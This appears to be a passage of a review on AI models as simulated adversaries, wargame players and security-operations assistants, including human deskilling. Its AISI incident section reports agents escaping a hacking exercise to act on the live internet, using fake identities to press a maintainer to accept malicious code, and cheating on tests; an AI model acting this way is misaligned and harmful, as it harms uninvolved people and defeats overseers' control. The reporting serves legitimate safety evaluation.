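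They therefore divided the work into steps. The system labels the user's message as one of eight strategies from a theory of conflict resolution, such as making threats, appealing to rules, or discussing what each side wants. It then picks a strategy for the reply, writes the reply, and scores how likely it is to calm the conflict. The simulated person starts out dissatisfied and stays that way until the user has repeatedly addressed both sides' interests. The user also sees alternative messages and can preview the likely response to each.

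Forty people took part in a test of the system. All of them watched a four-minute video about the strategies and received a written summary, and half also practised with the simulator. Each person then had a ten-turn argument by text, in a new scenario, with a researcher who didn't know which group they were in.

| Average uses in the final argument | Video only | Video and simulator |
|---|---|---|
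| Discussing interests | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Proposing a solution | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Threats and coercion | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Appeals to rules | 0.5 | About 0 |

The group that practised didn't score significantly higher on a quiz about the strategies, so practice seems to have helped people more with using the strategies than with remembering the names.

This is encouraging because the final opponent was a person, but that person was a researcher following the same theory as the simulator. The researcher opened aggressively, retaliated against threats and gave way after repeated cooperation. Participants may have learned to handle people who behave as the theory predicts, whereas some real colleagues treat a friendly offer as weakness. The comparison group also had no practice, so we can't tell from the study whether a simulated opponent works better than role play with a friend. The researchers counted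 the strategies people used, which doesn't establish that their arguments would end better.

### Experts and models in the same wargame

Wargames have long informed military planning, but they are slow and expensive to run with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could replace the players by comparing 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models are long out of date, but the design is still useful because people and models faced the same crisis.

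In the game, a US aircraft carrier group meets a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team first recommends when to open fire and whether to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then kills Chinese crew members by mistake, and the team plans a response. Teams can choose from 21 actions in all. For the simulated teams, a single model wrote a discussion between six players and then their decisions, in 80 games for each set-up.

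GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, the more capable models. But this count treats every action as equally important, and some mismatches were serious. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels.

The simulated players also lacked distinct characters. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team did. The players rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion, and Lamparth and colleagues call the result a "farcical harmony". A planner could not have used these models to learn how a reckless enemy commander would behave.

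### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, though all three now have successors. They played 21 games over 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Before every move, a model had to assess the situation and predict what its opponent would do, so the games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

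At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In the only exception, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and the referee's accident rule twice turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. The models never chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when they were losing.

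Deadlines seemed to change who won. These are the results against other models:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games, and its opponents took advantage of that. In games with a fixed final turn, it escalated sharply when it faced defeat by the deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. There were also few games.

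The 95% figure is not a forecast. No people played, so there is no human rate to compare it with. The scoring rewards escalation, and the profiles describe one leader as a risk-taker in a confrontation that resembles the early Cold War. Payne replies that each model played both leaders, and that the models behaved very differently with identical profiles. This is good evidence that the profiles didn't cause the differences between models, but the rules and profiles may still have made all three more willing to escalate. Payne also argues that such simulations are a powerful tool only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning, and these 21 games don't include that comparison.

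### What would show that a simulator is faithful?

Plausible play is weak evidence that a model can stand in for a real adversary, because the model's training data includes the same books that experts use to judge it. A model could argue well for a move that no government would make. The models in Payne's study wrote about credibility, escalation ladders and windows of opportunity in terms that any student of strategy would recognise, but they had learned from a large strategic literature and their prompts mentioned escalation control.

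A simulator can also seem realistic for only a short time. Shaikh and colleagues ranked replies from their full simulator and from a plainly instructed model without knowing which was which. On a scale where 1 means always ranked first, the full simulator scored 0.58 and the plain model 0.60 in the first three turns of a conversation. In the last three turns, they scored 0.82 and 0.29, a difference that a short demonstration would not have shown.

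A better test compares how often the model and real opponents make each choice in the same situation. Those opponents should be the kind of people the model is meant to stand in for. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) used a game in which a player can hunt a stag, which is worth five points but requires a partner's help, or catch a hare alone for one point. It measured agreement with expert judges on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Two large open models scored about 0.6, while 30 people with little knowledge of game theory scored 0.07. Such a model might be a fair stand-in for a game theorist, but it would be a poor one for the general public.

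A faithful simulator should also respond to the things that change people's behaviour. In the stag game, telling a model it was risk-averse or risk-seeking shifted its choices, unlike the pacifist and sociopath labels in the wargame. The tasks are so different that neither result shows whether a current model can play a convincing pacifist general. Also in the wargame, 94% of expert teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second, while 65% of teams that were restrained at first then became aggressive. For GPT-4o the figures were 100% and 86%, so its early restraint was a weaker sign of what it would do next.

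Testing changes that shouldn't matter is just as informative. The length of the written discussion changed how aggressive the simulated wargame teams were. If a planner can change the simulated outcome by asking for a longer transcript, the result depends too much on the set-up.

Researchers can check some simulators against records of real events. Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025) compared a simulated rescue mission with one carried out by real teams in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*. They also asked 12 users how realistic the system seemed, which is weaker evidence for the reasons above. The most useful check on a simulated practice partner is whether people do better against a real person after training with it.

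Nobody can run these checks for a nuclear war. Payne points out that we have only about 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, and no case of their use in a crisis between great powers. A simulated crisis may still help planners by revealing a move they hadn't considered, which they can then assess for themselves. But they shouldn't treat how often the models make that move as the probability that a real adversary would make it.

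### Learning the wrong lessons

People who train against a simulator learn its habits, including those that no real opponent shares. Payne's games include an example involving two models. In two games with deadlines, Gemini's reasoning cited GPT-5.2's record of holding back, and GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini on the same turn. An officer who had practised only against GPT-5.2 in open-ended games could easily have made the same mistake.

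Varying the opponent should help. A trainer could use models from several companies, change their goals and deadlines, and reward different behaviour in different sessions, so that no single trick keeps working. The trainee should also practise against a person before the real encounter.

That final session may also correct false confidence. After arguing with the researcher, participants in both groups of the rehearsal study rated themselves as less cooperative than they had at the start. The group that had practised with the simulator also described themselves as more forceful than the other group did, although they had made far fewer threats. Self-ratings were therefore a poor measure of what participants had learned.

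Organisations can also become overconfident, especially because simulated games are easy to repeat. Running more games reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a bias that every game shares. Suppose real leaders would use nuclear weapons in 5% of crises like those in a wargame, but the models do so in 95%. Running 1,000 games would then give an estimate of about 95%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

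If a model fails to break into a network, even 50 times, the network isn't necessarily secure, because the model may be too weak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes which tasks it can solve. A company that gave its simulated attacker little computing power would therefore learn little about an attacker with much more. Successful attacks also need checking, because AISI has found agents cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

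### When the exercise reaches real people

A model playing an attacker can do damage outside the exercise if it has real tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions in total on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

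Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. By AISI's totals, Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. Some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs weren't independent, and these figures are a poor guide to how often agents would go out of bounds in a new test.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who had no part in the test, refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

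AISI had given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' safety filters for hacking, to measure what a capable attacker could do. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

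The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring for this test.

AISI said it had mixed evidence on whether the agent thought everything was part of the game, and couldn't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out this kind of unsanctioned attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

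The people running a test can also mislead the model by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic says Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model given those instructions could easily mistake a real company's computer for part of the exercise.

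Restricting a simulated attacker's network access makes it less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. AISI now plans to allow only specific kinds of network access, monitor tests as they run, and require staff to justify any use of the internet. Another option is to copy the outside services an exercise needs into a closed network. In either case, the network itself should block everything else, because a limit set only in the prompt works only if the model follows it.

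## How do the roles fit together in a security operations centre?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its analysts first *triage* each alert, either closing it as harmless or escalating it for deeper investigation. Most alerts are harmless, but a closed alert may never be reviewed again. The evidence so far supports using models to gather information and draft reports, with much less support for letting them close alerts without a person checking.

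### One incident from alert to review

The suspicious website alert can involve every role. This is one way to divide the work:

| Stage | The model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | Simulated adversary: attacks a copy of the network to find out which intrusions trigger no alert | Guide: decide which logs the model can read and which machines it may never disconnect |
| Gathering evidence | Co-pilot: searches the logs, checks the website's reputation and finds the computer's owner | Supervise: look at what it searched and ask for anything missing |
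| Judging the alert | Assistant: explains an unfamiliar command when the analyst asks | Decide whether this is an attack |
| Containment | Co-pilot: drafts the quarantine order or sends it | Approve the quarantine, or reverse it afterwards |
| A week later | Simulated adversary: repeats the attack with small changes | Audit: reopen a sample of cases, including alerts the model called harmless |

The audit of closed alerts is the easiest part to skip, because unnoticed attacks prompt no complaints. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. False alarms are the usual complaint in SOC work, but these practitioners became more worried about missed attacks as they handed more of the work to models.

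### How an early error spreads

Several agents can share the model's part of the work, and Zhu describes four ways to connect them. An agent might misread the time zone in an alert and search the logs for an hour when nothing happened.

| Workflow | How it works | What happens to the error | Where a person could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes its output to the next | Every later agent works from the wrong hour, and the final report looks clean | After the first search, before other agents build on it |
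| Star | A coordinator sends questions to specialist agents and combines their answers | Other specialists may contradict one that is wrong, but if the coordinator chose the hour, they all search the wrong one | At the coordinator's instructions, and wherever specialists disagree |
| Parallel | Agents watch separate parts of the network and a central agent merges their reports | The error stays in one part, but an attack that crosses both may look minor in each | At the merge, by comparing which hours each agent covered |
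| Feedback | Agents detect, analyse, plan and act, then check the result and start again | A later round may correct the error, or may treat the silence as confirmation | Before any action, and after a fixed number of rounds |

Zhu recommends safeguards such as agents that verify others' work, a way to undo steps, and a limit on the number of rounds. He also argues that with overlapping agents, no single agent's error can dominate. This is true only if the agents make different errors, and he doesn't measure whether they do.

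*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents triage alerts when they have to find the evidence themselves. The 1,247 alerts came from four days of recorded network activity, and a staged attack caused 225 of them. Five common agent designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

Models seem to do much better when someone else has found the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified 96 of 100 alerts, but each alert came with a selected recording of network traffic. The two tests used different alerts, so the supplied evidence may not explain the whole gap.

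The agents in the harder test often made another form of the wrong-hour mistake by treating an empty search as evidence that nothing had happened. When their searches for surrounding activity found no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An analyst could catch many of these dismissals by checking what the agent searched for whenever it closes an alert after finding no records.

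Asking an agent to review its own decision introduced more errors than it corrected. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, while another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs.

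The 3.1% figure is less impressive than it looks, because escalating every alert from just two web-server detection rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts. Those two rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. The researchers also tested the new system on the same alerts they had used to identify the failures that guided its design. The test is good evidence that the five common designs are unreliable, but it provides little evidence of how well the new one would catch other kinds of attack.

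### What analysts ask for and what they keep

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% were about computer commands, usually what a command does. Another 22% were requests to write or edit text, and 11% were about code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries.

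Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decisions themselves. That may be right, but GPT-4 had no access to the company's security systems, and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data. They may have been reluctant to ask for a verdict because the model lacked the details of the case. The study also didn't measure whether the answers led to faster or better decisions. According to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, the researchers plan a follow-up with two years of data.

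*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of what analysts do when a model has access to the case and gives a verdict without being asked. Two researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC for 14 months. They built an agent that searches the logs, identifies a device's owner and drafts the closing report. It can read the SOC's systems but can't change them, so a bad run wastes time but doesn't disconnect anyone.

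Six other analysts used the agent on 108 cases. They kept at least some of its text in 91% of cases, its verdict in 67% and its recommended action in 69%. They removed the recommended action in the other 34 cases and never added a stronger one.

Some disagreements came from the analysts' local knowledge. The agent labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same tunnelling service, which looks suspicious in a log but is normal for a student to run. Thurner and colleagues heard about a similar problem from a SOC manager whose model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft.

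Analysts rarely used the agent until it attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted. They used it for 1.4% of the SOC's cases in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four, though the researchers made other changes in between. A screenshot is quick to check, and the text-only model couldn't have made it up. One analyst also caught an invented website address by asking the agent where the address had come from.

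This study is independent of the big vendors, but the researchers built the tool they were evaluating. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and analysts chose which cases to give the agent. Nobody reinvestigated the cases, so an analyst who wrongly overruled a correct warning would look the same as one who used good judgement. The three heaviest users thought the agent saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time, but the researchers had no measurements of how long cases took without it.

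### Microsoft's own evidence

Microsoft has published several studies of Security Copilot, its AI product for security work. In an early trial with 149 novices, those using it were 26% faster and 7% more accurate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that Microsoft was testing its own product and that nobody has independently replicated the trial. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports that participants were 35% more accurate and took 30% less time, but they were IT administrators rather than security analysts.

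Data from real SOCs are consistent with this. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) found that organisations that adopted the product resolved incidents in about 30% less time, but notes that they may also have hired more analysts or bought other software.

Tests of another vendor's product, Dropzone AI, had similar results. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts using the product were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate. The 148 participants investigated two alerts that had already been escalated (Virtualization Review, 2025), so the experiment couldn't show whether the product helps people notice attacks that a first check has dismissed.

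*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study, randomly assigned 167 security analysts to sort 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious, with or without an agent's help. Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from not having people read the emails that the agent judged harmless. The 6.5 figure also assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, it fell to 3.1.

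Bono also planted errors in the agent's verdicts. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. When it called a harmless email malicious, the groups did not clearly differ. Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it judges harmless, because people who review them mostly agree with it anyway.

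There is another option, which is to have people review some of those emails without seeing the verdict. Suppose the agent closes 1,000 emails and 50 are malicious, which matches the 5% error rate that Microsoft gave participants. These are the results at the rates found in the trial:

| Review of the 1,000 emails | Malicious emails caught | Harmless emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
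| Analysts see the agent's verdict | 27 | About 130 |
| Analysts don't see it | About 42 | About 330 |

Hiding the agent's verdict catches about 15 more malicious emails but adds about 200 false alarms. That is probably too many false alarms to justify hiding it for every email, but hiding it for a sample is reasonable and would also let the company estimate how often the agent is wrong.

### When detection outruns repair

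Faster detection helps only if someone can act on what it finds. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models for finding software flaws. The company also scans open-source software itself and publishes a ledger of the results. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, the total had reached 37,966 findings by 2 November, with 7,349 of them listed publicly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the public entries:

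| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Between 8 September and 2 November, the total grew by 11,813, while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

The ledger probably undercounts repairs. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the same day reports that maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 disclosed flaws, or about 12%. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own software. This omission is large, because CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The ledger is therefore a poor measure of the whole project, but it shows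 a backlog in open-source software.

People are the bottleneck at two points, the first of which is confirming that a flaw is real. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic has since offered maintainers a tool for requesting scans and checking the results themselves, which moves some of the review work to them. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had nine still to assess.

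Second, someone has to write and release a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

If a security operations centre adopts a model that doubles the number of alerts needing an analyst but doesn't add analysts, an infected computer may wait longer for attention than before. The centre should therefore measure the time from the first sign of an attack to its containment, rather than how many threats the model finds.

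### Approve first or contain first?

Letting the system act before an analyst is free can shorten that time. In the *approve-first* design, the model proposes disconnecting a computer, which stays online until an analyst agrees. In the *contain-first* design, the system disconnects the computer immediately, and an analyst can reconnect it later.

Practitioners disagree about whether the system should act automatically, and the answer may depend on the machine involved. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that automated actions were too risky. Another thought delay was riskier because, if the system locks an account by mistake, "the admin can unlock it the next day".

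Suppose a share *p* of alerts are real attacks. Each hour that a real attack continues costs *L*, and each hour that a harmless machine is offline costs *F*. An analyst reaches each alert after *t* hours and always judges it correctly. The average cost per alert is:

- approve first: *p* × *L* × *t*, the cost of delay
- contain first: (1 − *p*) × *F* × *t*, the cost of false alarms

Containing first is cheaper when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *L*). This threshold doesn't depend on the waiting time, so a longer queue makes both designs more expensive without changing which is cheaper. The table uses invented figures for 100 alerts, of which five are real attacks. The analyst takes two hours to reach each alert, and a continuing attack costs $5,000 an hour.

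| Machine | Cost of an hour offline | Approve first | Contain first | Contain first is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $50 | $50,000 | $9,500 | More than 1% of alerts are real |
| Payment server | $20,000 | $50,000 | $3.8 million | More than 80% of alerts are real |

Given these figures, the SOC should let the system quarantine laptops immediately but require approval before it quarantines payment servers. The SOC should also look for less disruptive first steps, such as blocking the suspicious website while the server keeps running.

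The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer. An attacker may copy a customer database in the first ten minutes, which would make an approval two hours later nearly worthless. Reconnecting a machine doesn't always undo the harm of disconnecting it, for example if it was running hospital equipment. An attacker who learns the rule could also trigger false alarms to knock machines offline.

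Analysts also make mistakes. If approval fatigue leads them to accept every proposal, the approve-first design still delays the response but provides little of the benefit of a human check. In the contain-first design, they can investigate while the attack is contained, and employees who lose their connection will quickly report a mistake. But an analyst under pressure from those employees may reconnect an infected machine too soon.

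Neither design helps when the model closes a real attack as harmless, because there is then no quarantine to approve or reverse. The audit of closed alerts is meant to catch those attacks.

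## Does long use of a model sharpen or weaken human skill?

To audit closed alerts, someone on the security team must still be able to investigate an alert without the model. People who let a model do a task tend to learn less from the task, while those who use one to study or to check their own work sometimes improve. But most experiments with language models last less than a day. Evidence about months or years of use is mixed and comes mainly from other kinds of AI.

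### What to measure

Suppose an analyst has worked with a model for a year. Their employer could measure three abilities, and each could have changed in a different direction:

| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Performance with the model | The analyst handles alerts with the model's help |
| Performance without it | The analyst handles similar alerts alone |
| Catching the model's errors | The analyst reviews the model's verdicts, some of which the employer has made wrong |

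Good results with the model can hide a decline in people's ability to work without it or to catch its errors. Even an analyst who works well alone may miss the model's errors because they don't bother to check.

*Deskilling* also needs the right comparison. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect of assistance on skill after *t* rounds as:

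λₜ = unaided performance after assistance − unaided performance if the same people had never had assistance

Researchers can't observe how the same person would perform both after using the AI and after never using it, so they need a comparison group of similar people who never used it. Suppose all analysts start by judging 60 of 100 alerts correctly. A year later, those who used a model get 65 right without it, and those who never had one get 75 right. The effect is −10, although nobody got worse. The paper counts any negative value as a sign of deskilling, but these analysts learned less than the comparison group and didn't lose any skill. New staff may never acquire the skills that experienced staff risk losing.

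### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy and doesn't involve a language model. Doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared only procedures done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after its introduction. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after.

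The study was observational and had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the main criticisms. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if doctors had really lost skill.

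Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
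| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often at the end and three less often.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors may have got used to searching less carefully without losing the ability to search well. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps. A hospital that plans to keep its AI is more like the Polish centres.

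In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), some staff who plan radiotherapy treatments with AI reported getting worse at planning by hand and at checking quality, and one argued for regular manual practice. These reports are mostly their own impressions, not test results.

### Learning with a language model

Studies of language models have mostly tested whether people learn something new. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students one of two versions of GPT-4 for mathematics practice. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton). Compared with students who had neither, practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the models away, the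 GPT Base students scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. GPT Tutor avoided most of that harm, but it seems to have given students little or no lasting advantage.

According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most students with GPT Base asked it for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. Some of the harm may therefore have come from copying wrong answers, which is a smaller problem with current models.

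Using an assistant can leave people less able to solve problems alone, even when its answers are correct. In an experiment reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), some people solved 11 fraction problems with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the correct solutions, while others worked without it. Everyone then did three more problems alone. Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of these problems and the others solved 77%. Assistant users who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65% and skipped more problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations scored 76%. The groups had done about equally well on a test at the start.

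Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. The people who asked for answers had missed some practice, and they may also have been less willing to work after the assistant disappeared without warning, especially as their pay didn't depend on getting answers right. The experiment provides good evidence that a model can reduce effort, but little about the effects of years of use.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 working programmers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill that matters most for catching a model's errors. The group with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference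 that could be due to chance.

The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Anthropic, which published the research, gives these results:

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
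| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix problems | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people who used the assistant to understand the code averaged about 69%, close to the score of those who worked alone. The other 12 averaged about 33%. These groups are small, and because people chose their own approach, the more capable developers may have asked better questions. People without the assistant also ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to debug.

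A person who hasn't learned how a piece of work fits together will also struggle to check it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users produced more accurate code but scored much lower on questions about it, even though they could review each edit and read a summary of the agent's work. Those who pasted in the instructions or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least.

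All the students then had to extend their own code without the agent. The agent's users did slightly better, but only because they started with better code, and they did worse after adjusting for that. The quiz partly tested memory, since students answered it without seeing their full code, and the experiment didn't test whether they could spot an agent's mistakes. But among the agent's users, novices submitted code as accurate as that of experts and understood it less well, which shows why a user's finished work is a poor guide to whether they can supervise an agent.

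### When people get better

The clearest long-term gains come from board games. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They estimated how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, and they also played more previously unrecorded moves. Because a program judged the moves, players who had memorised the openings it rates highly would score well, but they still had to remember and use what they had learned without the program's help.

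Chess computers had a similar but less even effect. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites research in which training with them raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Lower-rated players gained the most, while players at world-champion level didn't improve.

Language models can also teach, sometimes with less effort from the learner. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 2,238 people a short lesson on professional writing. Some then practised on a cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote their text, while others practised alone. Those with the tool typed about a quarter as much during practice. When they later wrote without it, their letters were better by 0.38 standard deviations, and they were still ahead a day later. In another experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had improved learned as much as those who practised with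 the tool.

The test partly favoured the tool, because raters scored the letters on the same five principles the tool applied. When other people chose whom to interview, practising with AI gave a smaller advantage (54%, against 50% for practising alone). The experiment also covered only one narrow kind of writing.

An experiment with patent lawyers is more relevant to skilled work. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* describes how the economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. Lawyers with an AI tool wrote better drafts, and the gain was 0.38 standard deviations after 90 days. The lawyers then reviewed a patent application without AI. Those with at least seven years' experience did better if they had used the tool. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain,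 but more of them did either very well or very badly. Google funded the experiment, and only 91 lawyers completed it, so the result needs repeating. Of these studies, it comes closest to testing whether months of working with a language model change a professional's ability to find faults.

Better unaided results don't always mean more skill. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* describes an experiment with 91 law students, in which those who had used AI to summarise legal sources did better at applying them without AI. The researchers' account in National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?* suggests this was because the second task built on the first and the AI had improved their starting material. When all the students later used AI to revise their memos, weak memos got better but strong ones often got worse.

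In a call centre study that Yao cites, workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. They may have learned from its suggestions, though ordinary experience could also have made them faster.

### Why some people learn and others don't

People usually learn more when they do some of the reasoning themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people's later skill depended more on how much independent reasoning they kept doing than on how often they asked for help. But the people who practised cover letters with AI worked less and learned more, so effort isn't the whole explanation. They may have learned more because people can learn to write a letter by reading a good one, whereas the answer "7/12" doesn't show anyone how to subtract fractions. People can also learn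 a method from code, but only if they read it.

Effort without feedback may teach very little. The people who practised writing letters on their own did no better the next day than people who hadn't practised. A Go player can compare every move with the program's choice, and soon finds out who won. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma, or an analyst who dismisses a real attack as harmless, usually gets no such correction.

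Practice without help makes people recall what they know and reveals gaps in their knowledge. Go and chess players get this practice regularly because tournaments ban computers. But the Polish doctors also kept doing some colonoscopies without AI. If their skill did fall, unaided work wasn't enough to protect it, perhaps because they didn't find out what they had missed.

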